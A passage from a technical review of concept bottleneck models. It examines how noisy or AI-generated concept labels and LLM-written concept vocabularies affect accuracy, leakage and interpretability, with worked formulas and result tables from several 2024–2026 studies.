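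Their method, Concept Preference Optimization, adapts a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The student draws a concept value $c'$ at random according to its own score, and the loss compares that draw with the label $c$. The label only has to be preferable to the draw and need not be correct. Writing $\pi_\theta(c\mid x)$ for the probability that the student assigns to $c$, and $\pi_0$ for a starting assumption about the concepts, the objective is

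$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid x)}{\pi_0(c\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(c'\mid x)}{\pi_0(c'\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments $\pi_0$ treats yes and no as equally likely and drops out. If the draw matches the label, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing from that label. If they differ, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln \pi_\theta(c\mid x)$.

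On average, then, each update equals the cross-entropy update multiplied by the student's probability of disagreeing with the label. Penaloza and colleagues prove that noise therefore changes the gradient less than it would under cross-entropy. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because halving the cross-entropy loss would also satisfy it. Wrong labels also keep most of their influence. If the student gives a striped wing a probability of 0.9 and the label is wrongly "no", the update to the score shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81. If the label is correctly "yes", it shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

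The published gradient also determines where the score settles. If a share $q$ of the labels for some kind of photograph are yes, the upward and downward pushes balance when

$$q(1-p)^2 = (1-q)p^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, cross-entropy leads to a score of 0.9 and the new loss to 0.75. Scores move toward the middle but stay on the same side of 0.5. The move toward the middle agrees with what Penaloza and colleagues saw. In one example, after a block had covered the bird, the model trained with the new loss scored "white underparts" at 0.53, while the cross-entropy model scored it at 0.01. Because scores stay on the same side of 0.5, an ideal student still adopts the labeler's most common answer, but with less confidence. A striped wing that the labeler misses nine times in ten would score 0.25 instead of 0.1, and the student would still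 get it wrong.

Even without added noise, the method raised joint models' task accuracy on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues also tried more realistic errors. CUB's crowdworkers had rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 4, so in one experiment the researchers flipped 10% of the most confident labels and up to 40% of the least confident. With these errors, the new loss reached 79.3% task accuracy and a concept AUC of 0.913, compared with 73.3% and 0.876 for cross-entropy.

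In another experiment they altered labels within groups of related concepts, as when someone mistakes red wings for brown ones. With 40% of groups altered, task accuracy was 78.0% with the new loss and 68.2% with cross-entropy. Concept AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.695 and 0.652 respectively. The new loss protected task accuracy much better than concept prediction, since accuracy stayed within two points of its value with clean labels while concept AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.695.

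### Errors that a model makes

Independent flips imitate an AI labeler poorly, because an AI labeler tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs. Park and colleagues tried some alternatives, including errors confined to groups of related concepts and errors linked to wrong species labels. Grouped errors reduced concept accuracy slightly more at high noise levels but otherwise followed the same pattern. However, the errors within each group were still chosen at random, so these tests resemble a careless labeler more than one that defines "grey back" differently.

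In their most informative experiment, they gave ChatGPT CUB's own vocabulary and asked which concepts each species has. They report that its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. Random answers would match half of all yes-or-no labels, so the figure probably measures something stricter, such as overlap among the concepts marked present. A bottleneck trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% task accuracy, 5.8 points below the one trained on human labels. By comparison, flipping a fifth of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 24 points.

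The contrast makes sense if we think of the concept labels as a code for the species. ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same labels, and a consistent code can identify a bird even if half the labels are wrong. Random flips break that consistency. Tests with random flips therefore exaggerate how much an AI labeler's errors would hurt the answers, and they show little about how far the concepts could drift while the answers stay good. Park and colleagues call for a systematic study of the errors in concept labels from language models.

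Work from 2026 has only partly answered that call. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) still corrupts labels independently, at rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, though it adds a useful comparison with missing labels. On a dataset called ASIA, hiding 90% of the concept labels left task accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by 1.8 points. Wrong labels were more harmful overall, which suggests that a labeler should leave doubtful concepts blank. (For yes-or-no concepts, a 90% flip rate is closer to inversion than to noise, since an ideal student would learn the opposite of each concept.)

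Skirzyński and colleagues used more realistic errors, ones that a model actually made. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, which differ in body parts such as feet and knees according to a known rule. They trained one concept bottleneck model on true labels for 12 concepts and another on CLIP's labels for the same 12. Task accuracy was 77.6% with the true labels and 71.9% with CLIP's. The researchers then supplied the true concept values wherever a correction seemed likely to change the answer. Accuracy rose to 85.7% in the model trained on true labels but fell to 53.6% in the one trained on CLIP's, little better than guessing.

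Wrong labels are only part of the explanation. When the researchers rounded the CLIP-labeled model's own scores to yes or no, accuracy on the affected robots dropped by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 when they replaced the scores with the true values. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the extra information in the unrounded scores. The CLIP-labeled model also used the Label-free CBM design, so the two models differed in more than their labels.

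The same pattern appears on real photographs. With 25 CUB species, a bottleneck trained on the raw human labels classified 39.6% of birds correctly, and correcting every concept raised this to 70.6%. The same correction lowered Label-free CBM's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. This was a single run, and the raw crowdworker labels put the human-labeled model at a disadvantage. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts labeled by clinicians, the two models started with similar accuracy, at 69.0% and 69.7%. Correcting up to five concepts raised the accuracy of the model trained on clinicians' labels to 83.8% and lowered the other's to 60.2%.

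Skirzyński and colleagues also isolated the effect of where errors fall when someone corrects a trained model, rather than labels its training data. They compared corrections from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with those from a simulated expert. Both were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's errors were spread evenly, while the language model was right only half the time about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved only 11%. When only their answers about knees were swapped, their results swapped too.

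Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a model's errors will do. One response is to estimate how reliable each label is. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) measures the uncertainty of concept labels from language models, with statistical guarantees that do not depend on the distribution of the data, and uses it in training. This should help most when the wrong labels also have high uncertainty. Mistakes made with high confidence and repeated across many similar inputs are harder to catch this way.

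Correcting such mistakes takes information from outside the labeler. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues ask experts to label a small sample of images. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from nearby examples and is less certain when they are farther away, then spreads those labels to the remaining images. It works in the vision-language model's embedding space, where similar images lie close together. This can help because a model that labels a concept badly may still place images that share it near each other. Labeling as little as 1% of the data gave more accurate concepts than relying on the vision-language model alone. The method depends on the embedding space separating the cases that matter. If striped and plain wings lie close together when the bird is backlit, the experts' labels will spread from one to the other.

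## AI labels compared with expert labels

The most direct way to judge an AI labeler is to have it label images that experts have already labeled, using the same concepts, and compare the answers. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole and colleagues, *Machine Learning*, 2026) does this. Every labeler used the human vocabulary of concepts, so any difference comes from the labels, not the choice of concepts.

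They used three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of one object in a room, with 42 concepts for the object's size and shape and the colors of the object, wall and floor. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "wearing necktie" and "pointy nose", and the task is to tell men from women. CUB has its usual 112 concepts and 200 bird species.

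### How often the labelers agree with the experts

The labelers were CLIP, Grounding DINO (a detector) and LLaVA (a vision-language model). Precision is the share of a labeler's positive labels that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the concepts present that the labeler finds. The table gives precision, then recall, both averaged over concepts.

| Labeler | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
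|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Shapes3d, which has the simplest pictures, got the worst labels. Five of its 42 concepts are true of each picture (three colors, a size and a shape), so about 12% of a random labeler's yes answers would be correct. LLaVA's precision is barely higher than that. Debole and colleagues doubt that these models are unfamiliar with colors and shapes, and suspect that synthetic images differ too much from the models' training data. If so, a labeler can label the same concept accurately in one kind of image but not in another.

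CLIP's figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used expert labels to set each concept's cutoff for converting similarity scores into yes or no. Someone using CLIP because they lack expert labels could not do this.

The high figures on CUB call for more caution. The question template printed in the preprint gives LLaVA the image's class, which on CUB is the species, before asking about the concept. CUB's reference labels describe species rather than individual photographs, so a model that has learned that crows have black wings can match the labels without using the image.

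Grounding DINO may have had similar help if Debole and colleagues kept VLG-CBM's usual step of searching each image only for the concepts listed for its class. De Santis and colleagues measured how much information such lists carry by replacing the concept names with random phrases like "bird pizza". The resulting model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Accuracy dropped substantially, with both random and real concepts, when the detector had to search every image for every concept.

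### Good answers from poor concepts

The researchers then trained students on these labels and tested both their answers and their concepts. The published concept scores are confusing because the preprint and the journal version both give many "AUC" values far below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. On CUB, for example, two of the AI-labeled students average 0.25, which would mean that they rank photographs backward quite reliably. In *Concepts Worth Having*, the later paper from the same group, the same designs on the same data have much higher values, nearly all above 0.5.

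The older numbers would make sense as areas under the precision-recall curve. On that measure, random guessing scores the share of positive labels, which is between 14% and 22% on these datasets, and all the older values are higher. Whatever the cause, the later figures are the ones to use. The table combines them with the leakage scores from the journal version.

| Dataset | Student and source of its labels | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
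|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Ordinary bottleneck, experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Ordinary bottleneck, experts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| | LaBo, CLIP | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
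| | VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| CUB | Ordinary bottleneck, experts | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LaBo, CLIP | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

On CelebA, all three AI-labeled students distinguish men from women slightly better than the expert-labeled one, even though their concepts are much less accurate. The most extreme case is Label-free CBM on CUB, which identifies birds almost as well as the student trained on the reference labels, although its concept scores are slightly worse than guessing.

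The image network partly explains this. For CUB, Debole and colleagues followed common practice and started from a network that could already classify bird species. A concept layer that combines this network's features into 112 numbers can keep much of the information about the species, whatever concepts the numbers are named after. LaBo was the only design without such a network, and the researchers blame its task F1 of 0.27 on the lack of bird training.

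Bad labels sometimes lead to bad answers. VLG-CBM failed at the red pill task, and the student trained on LLaVA's labels also failed, with a task F1 of 0.54. A user who sees only the answers would notice a problem in those cases, but not on CelebA.

### The leakage score

To find out how the students manage this, Debole and colleagues developed a leakage score. It compares what can be predicted from the student's concept scores with what can be predicted from the expert labels. They first sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly the expert labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two simple linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first $\ell$ concepts. One uses the student's scores, the other the expert labels, and the difference in F1 is

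$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{student}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{expert}}(\ell).$$

The first few concepts should reveal little about the answer. If the student's versions reveal more than the expert labels do, they contain something extra. The score averages the positive gaps over all values of $\ell$ and divides by the largest average possible:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{expert}}(\ell).$$

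Suppose there are three concepts, and the expert labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 when one, two and three concepts are used. If a student's scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, the gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.05. With the negative gap counted as zero, the average gap is 0.13. $Z$ is 0.33, so the leakage is 0.4.

The researchers tested the leakage score on 10,000 simulated examples with 16 concepts, four of which determined the answer. Random concept scores gave a leakage of 0.02, and true concepts with added noise gave 0.001. Concept scores with the answer hidden in them gave between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on the noise. When the researchers mixed the true concepts into one another, leakage was about 0.6, even though mixing adds no information to the set as a whole. The leakage score therefore also counts information that has moved from one concept to another. A measure that takes all the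 true concepts as known, like the earlier one based on uncertainty in bits, would not count it.

A low leakage score is harder to interpret. Debole and colleagues point out that a student that answers badly cannot outperform the expert labels, so its score will be low whatever its concepts contain. This applies to VLG-CBM on Shapes3d. On CUB, a student also has little room to outperform the reference labels, because they give every photograph of a species the same description and so nearly identify the species. In their random-phrase experiment, De Santis and colleagues found severe leakage on CUB in the original VLG-CBM design, which is hard to reconcile with a leakage score of 0.02 unless the score misses most of the leakage.

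The reported link between leakage and good answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because only models with good answers can score high on leakage. This explains part of the rank correlation between task F1 and leakage, which was 0.64 across 75 trained models and 0.97 on CUB alone.

The leakage score is more informative on CelebA, because the 39 concepts do not fully determine a person's gender, which leaves room for extra information. The student trained on expert labels also leaks there, scoring 0.41, about the same as LaBo. The student trained on LLaVA's labels has the highest score in the study, 0.99, although LLaVA's CelebA labels were the most accurate of the three. The prompt may be responsible. If it names the class, as the template in the preprint does, LLaVA is given the person's gender before it labels a concept such as lipstick, and its labels for every concept could then contain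 information about gender. This can't be the only cause of high leakage, since VLG-CBM reached 0.92 with labels from a detector.

### What one concept score contains

Disentanglement measures whether each of the student's scores is about one concept only. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the expert labels from all the student's scores. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of score $i$'s usefulness that goes to predicting expert concept $j$. The disentanglement of score $i$ is

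$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

This measure is 1 if the score helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. On CUB, the expert-labeled student averages 0.75, the value for a score that helps equally with about three of the 112 concepts and not with the rest. The two students that rely on CLIP average 0.19, which corresponds to about 46 concepts.

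Some individual scores also carry information about other concepts. On Shapes3d, the "green object" score of the CLIP-based students also responds to green floors, green walls, and lime floors, walls and objects. CLIP apparently detects a greenish color somewhere in the picture without tying it to the object. On CelebA, the "wearing lipstick" score learned from LLaVA also helps to predict arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. The score may partly measure whether the person is a woman, but these features also occur together in the photographs, which could explain the overlap.

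On all three datasets, the student trained on expert labels has far better disentanglement than the one trained on AI labels. Real concepts are often correlated and naturally overlap somewhat, so even a good student can score below 1, but these correlations are the same for both students.

### Adding a few hundred expert labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues, the same group, respond to these findings by arguing that a small number of expert labels repairs much of the damage. Their method, VH-CBM, starts with 40 randomly chosen images that experts have labeled. It adds 60 more in each of five rounds, in which experts label the concepts the method predicts with the least certainty. The total of 340 images is 0.7% of the training images for Shapes3d, 1.4% for CelebA and 7% for CUB.

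The Gaussian process described earlier then spreads these labels to the other images. How much one image influences another depends on the distance between their embeddings $z$ and $z'$:

$$K(z,z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right).$$

The method learns $\alpha$ and $\rho$ from the data. At a distance of $\rho$, the value is 61% of its maximum, and at $3\rho$ it is about 1%. When concepts exclude one another, such as an object being red or being blue, evidence for one counts against the others.

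The researchers added a fourth dataset, Derma, with about 10,000 images of skin lesions. Its seven concepts are types of lesion, so labeling a concept amounts to making a diagnosis. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The table shows concept AUC on all four datasets.

| Labels used for the concepts | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only, best of three designs | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
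| 340 expert-labeled images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 340 expert-labeled images, VH-CBM with CLIP embeddings | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 340 expert-labeled images, VH-CBM with DINO embeddings | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| All expert labels, ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The student models trained on AI labels learned almost nothing about skin lesion concepts, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57. With 340 expert-labeled images, VH-CBM did about as well as a concept bottleneck model trained on all the expert labels. It improved results least on CUB, because Grounding DINO's labels already gave an AUC of 0.91 there. On CelebA, it still did much worse than a fully supervised model.

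Most of the improvement comes from the expert labels rather than the method. On every dataset except CUB, an ordinary bottleneck trained on the same number of expert-labeled images beats all three AI-labeled designs by a wide margin. Spreading the labels through the embedding space adds another 1 to 12 points. With DINO embeddings, a simple linear classifier did as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma.

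DINO (a different model from the detector Grounding DINO) was trained on images without text, so it has no information about what people call a "striped wing". In that version of the method, the AI is used only to find which images resemble each other, and the experts define each concept. The result therefore strongly supports collecting expert labels, but gives only weak support to the idea that AI labels need just a little correction.

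VH-CBM's confidence levels are also more trustworthy, with an average calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the AI-labeled students. The fully supervised bottleneck also had high error, at 0.32 to 0.41, so expert labels alone do not fix calibration. Good calibration is useful here because the method's uncertainty estimates determine what the experts are asked next.

### What a guarantee on AI labels covers

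Li and Huai try to make AI labels more reliable without any expert concept labels. Their method, ULCBM, starts with a language model's concepts for each class and uses Grounding DINO to detect them in the images. It keeps a concept if the detector's confidence is at least $1-\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps more labels. The statistical guarantee concerns the choice of $\lambda$.

The method scores the concepts kept for an image in three ways. Discriminability compares their similarity to the image with that of concepts from other classes. Coverage asks whether they represent the full list for the class, and diversity whether they differ from one another. Each score is a loss, so lower is better. On a set of $N$ images held out for calibration, the method finds the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average loss satisfies

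$$\hat{R}(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit that the user has chosen. With 1,000 images and a limit of 0.2, the average must be at most 0.1992. The small margin allows for chance in the calibration set. The method does this for all three losses and uses the largest of the three values of $\lambda$. Li and Huai prove that the expected losses on new images then stay within their limits, as long as the new images and the calibration images are interchangeable.

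But all three losses are calculated from the similarity of embeddings, not from whether a concept is actually present, and keeping more concepts can only lower them or leave them unchanged. For example, every kept concept adds a similarity that is never negative to the discriminability loss, so a wrong label reduces the loss too. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how many labels are wrong, and meeting it can require accepting doubtful ones.

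Li and Huai show a photograph for which the method removes a mistaken "yellow eyes" label. According to their formulas, it removes the label because the detector's confidence is below the cutoff. Task accuracy on CUB rose to 75.5%, from 74.4% for VLG-CBM, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the concepts, because students can answer well from poor ones. A guarantee about agreement with experts would need a calibration set labeled by experts.

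### Errors in the reference labels

The expert labels that these comparisons treat as the truth contain errors of their own. De Santis and colleagues point out, for example, that noise in CUB's original crowdworker labels limits the agreement that even a perfect labeler could reach.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. If the AI is right with probability $a$ and the reference with probability $r$, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

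$$ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

Suppose AI and expert labels for a yes-or-no concept agree 74% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the expert labels are 90% accurate, the AI is right 80% of the time. If the expert labels are only 80% accurate, the AI is right 90% of the time and is the better labeler. Agreement alone can't distinguish these cases without a separate estimate of the experts' error rate.

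However, noise cannot explain the overall pattern. The Shapes3d labels come from the settings used to generate each picture, so they contain little human error, yet the AI labels were worst on that dataset. On CUB, the majority vote within each species had removed much of the disagreement among crowdworkers before Debole and colleagues made their comparison.

CelebA's concepts include "attractive", "big nose", "chubby" and "young", which two careful people can label differently without either making a mistake. The low agreement between AI and reference labels on CelebA therefore probably reflects both different standards and errors. A different standard can still mislead someone reading the model's explanations if they assume it matches their own.

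The comparison between students also favors the one trained on the reference labels, because it learns their quirks and matching those quirks raises its test score. A student trained on AI labels would score higher if it were tested against labels from the same AI. De Santis and colleagues ran that kind of test with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, and the student's concept AUC on CUB was 0.90. They note that this shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. GPT-4.1 itself did much less well against human labels.

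### Newer labelers

Debole and colleagues compared labelers that were modest models even at the time. They acknowledge that larger models might do better, but left them out because of their cost. De Santis and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-4.1, against CUB's human labels, using 293 of the 312 original attributes and 25 photographs per attribute.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with human labels |
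|---|---|
| Concept name and a grid of 25 photographs | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 25 example photographs of the concept | 69.5% |
| Concept name, examples, and one photograph at a time | 74.0% |

Adding examples and showing the model one photograph at a time both helped. Examples matter because a name like "long tail" doesn't specify how long the tail must be. In this test the examples came from the human labels, so part of the improvement is again due to human input. Showing one photograph at a time helped more, probably because the model could attend to each photograph's details. It also takes 25 times as many calls, which the researchers estimate would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

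These figures can't be compared directly with the precision and recall of the older labelers, which are for a different set of CUB labels, so they don't show how much labelers have improved. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, and later models may well agree with people more often. The gain from single photographs shows that some of the disagreement came from how the researchers asked rather than from a different understanding of the concept.

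The examples could cause labeling errors if some of them show the wrong concept. De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing 5 of the 25 examples of each target concept with photographs of another concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly identified the target concept in 23.2% of photographs that showed only the other concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary photographs without the target concept. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that the model relies mainly on the concept's name. However, the model was tested on only one photograph of the other concept per target, or 293 in all, too few to rule out an effect of several percentage points.

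The 19.8% false-alarm rate is a bigger concern. If a concept is present in a tenth of photographs and the labeler finds every one of them, only 36% of its positive labels are correct at that rate. However, some of those false alarms may be concepts that the human labelers missed.

The choice of labeler also affects how well a student model can learn the labels. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model with 241 billion parameters, the student's concept AUC against its own labeler fell from 0.90 to 0.74 on CUB and from 0.89 to 0.71 on ImageNet. InternVL3.5 also wrote the concept names, which were vaguer than GPT-4.1's, so the labels are only part of the reason for the drop. Task accuracy on CUB, averaged over several levels of sparsity, hardly changed (74.0% compared with 74.2%), so it would not have revealed the drop in concept AUC.

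## Studies of the concept lists that AI models write

In the studies comparing AI labels with expert labels, people chose the vocabulary that every labeler used. Usually a language model writes both the vocabulary and the labels, and even perfect labels can't make up for a poor vocabulary. For example, if a bottleneck detects bird feeders correctly but has no concept for wing bars, its explanations will refer to feeders.

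### How researchers request and filter a list

Most image vocabularies still come from the requests that Oikarinen and colleagues sent to GPT-3. Each request begins with the same two worked examples for every dataset, which *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* prints in full. In the request about what is usually seen around a class, one example is the tench, a freshwater fish, and its list contains a pond, fish, a net, a rod, a reel, a hook and bait. This list reflects how an angler sees a tench. It also encourages the language model to name things in the background, such as a fishing rod, which may predict "tench" very well without being part of the fish.

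Mechanical filters then shorten the list. They remove a concept if its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a class name, or above 0.9 with a concept already on the list. (Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, with 1 as the maximum.) For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the six requests per class produced 26 concepts on average, and 17 remained after filtering. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* allows 50 characters per concept instead of 30 and removes concepts whose similarity to every training image is below 0.2, but none of these filters checks whether a radiologist would use the concept.

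Filtering concepts with an object detector has a different weakness, because the detector can accept a phrase when its objects are present but its action is not. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests the detector OWLv2 on 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", where only one phrase fits the photograph. The detector accepted 99.6% of the correct phrases, but also 97% of the wrong ones. A concept such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" can therefore stay in the vocabulary even though its labels record only that a dog and a frisbee are present.

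Vocabularies for text vary more in how much people contribute. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) starts from a short human list for film reviews (acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography) and uses ChatGPT to extend it. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, leave people out. A language model predicts which yes-or-no concepts a human labeler would check and specifies which of them depend on earlier ones. It then labels a sample of texts, and the method drops any concept whose labels look random (their entropy is close to the maximum).

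That test is crude because entropy is highest when half the labels are yes, whether or not they are correct. The method would drop "praises the food" if half of all reviews praised the food and the model labeled every one correctly. If the model assigned a concept to 5% of texts at random, the entropy would be only 0.29 bits out of a possible 1, and the method would probably keep the concept.

### What remains on the lists

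Debole and colleagues examined the filtered bird vocabularies published with three well-known methods. Label-free CBM's list included "a Mohs hardness of 10", a property of diamond. LaBo's included a claim that something was named after the painter Grandma Moses, apparently a false story about Anna's hummingbird. VLG-CBM's included "a trackpad or mouse". All three lists described bird calls, which no photograph can show. VLG-CBM's detector was supposed to remove such concepts, but "a loud caw" remained, so the detector must have drawn a high-confidence box for it in at least one photograph.

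The lists were also much longer than the human one. Experts' models use 112 concepts for CUB, compared with 370 for Label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. (The figure of 370 probably precedes Label-free CBM's last filter, since the finished model had 211.)

Medical lists have similar problems. For ISIC2018, a collection of skin lesion photographs, De Santis and colleagues found that language models often proposed concepts that are not visual, such as "warm to the touch", or not in the data, such as "medical report". A doctor may sensibly check for warmth in person, but the models seem to have listed features of the disease rather than features that the photographs could show.

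Odd concepts would matter little if they didn't affect the model's predictions, but a reader can't easily tell whether they do. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, which changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. An explanation that shows only the top five concepts can therefore look sensible even when lower-weighted concepts determine the prediction.

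### Why random concepts can predict so well

Poor concepts often do little damage to task accuracy, because a model with a long concept list can be accurate almost regardless of what is on the list. Srivastava and colleagues showed this in 2024 by setting the concept layer's weights at random, so that each "concept" was an arbitrary mixture of the underlying image network's features, and training only the final layer. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, this model came close to the best achievable accuracy when the final layer could use enough of the random concepts.

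To see why, suppose the image network computes just two features, $a$ and $b$, and two random concepts have the scores $2a+b$ and $a-b$. Adding the scores gives $3a$, and subtracting twice the second from the first gives $3b$. The final layer can therefore recover both features, whatever the concepts are called.

The same holds for any number of features. Let $w$ be the weights of an ordinary linear classifier on $d$ features, and let $k$ be the number of random concepts. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a final layer on those concepts can reproduce the ordinary classifier's output with an expected squared error of at most

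$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \quad\text{for } k\ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as the list grows and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. Label-free CBM's ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on top of a network with 2,048 features. With that many scores, the vocabulary itself puts hardly any limit on what an unrestricted final layer could compute.

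Restricting the final layer is therefore the natural remedy. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts as the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. The table shows task accuracy when this number is 5, and the average over six settings from 5 to 30.

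| Concept layer | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average | CUB, NEC 5 | CUB, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 41.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% | 73.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 60.3% | 67.9% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 73.2% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, the limit works as intended. With five concepts per class, the random layer falls far behind the other two. On CUB, however, the random layer beats Label-free CBM by 15 points. The image network used for CUB was already trained on birds, and the final layer can use the five most useful of 512 arbitrary mixtures for each species.

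VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB barely changes with the limit on the number of concepts, but this doesn't show that its concepts are good. De Santis and colleagues' "bird pizza" phrases also worked with very few concepts, as about 1.5 were enough to cover 95% of the total contribution to a prediction. Because the labels depend on the class, a phrase on the crow's list can become little more than another name for "crow". Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this, because one such concept is enough to identify the class.

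When the detector searched every image for every phrase, real concepts did slightly better than random ones if only a few were used. In De Santis and colleagues' method, real names did clearly better with three to five concepts per prediction, but random names did about as well with ten or more. Task accuracy is therefore informative about a vocabulary only if the explanations are short and the labels don't depend on the class.

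*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests how much the choice of concepts matters when they all come from a language model. Task accuracy was 38.6% with 50 bird concepts that the model ranked as important, and 10.9% with 50 chosen at random. With 200 concepts, the random selection did better, at 65.5% compared with 60.2% for the ranked one. The gap at 50 concepts is partly due to coverage, since at least one ranked concept was detected in 45% of the photographs, compared with 23% for the random concepts.

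### Whose categories these are

There is little direct evidence about the concept lists that AI models write. The clearest result concerns a single model, GPT-3.5, whose lists vary considerably between runs. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports five runs of the whole process on CIFAR-100 with the same prompts. For each pair of lists, the researchers matched concepts whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.75, then divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined. The average was 0.48. If the lists are equal in length, about a third of the concepts on each have no match on the other, even by this fairly loose standard. A different list from another model family would therefore be hard to interpret without first measuring how much each model's lists vary between runs.

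De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, but both models were only naming features already found inside a trained classifier, so the comparison can't show whether model families propose different concepts.

A language model can also choose how to group the classes. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* uses GPT-4 to sort a list of classes into one level of broader categories, then to write concepts for both the classes and the categories. The instruction gives no purpose or scheme for the sorting, so GPT-4 could reasonably put a dolphin under mammals or under sea animals, and the concepts for those two categories would differ.

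There is even less evidence of cultural or linguistic skew. The published prompts are in English, and the usual checks measure similarity between embeddings, presence in the images and success at prediction. A list could pass all of these checks and still reflect one group's way of dividing up the subject. The example of the angler's tench shows that such a slant can enter through the examples in the prompt, but a single case can't show how common the slant is or how much of it comes from the model.

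### Letting the data overrule the proposals

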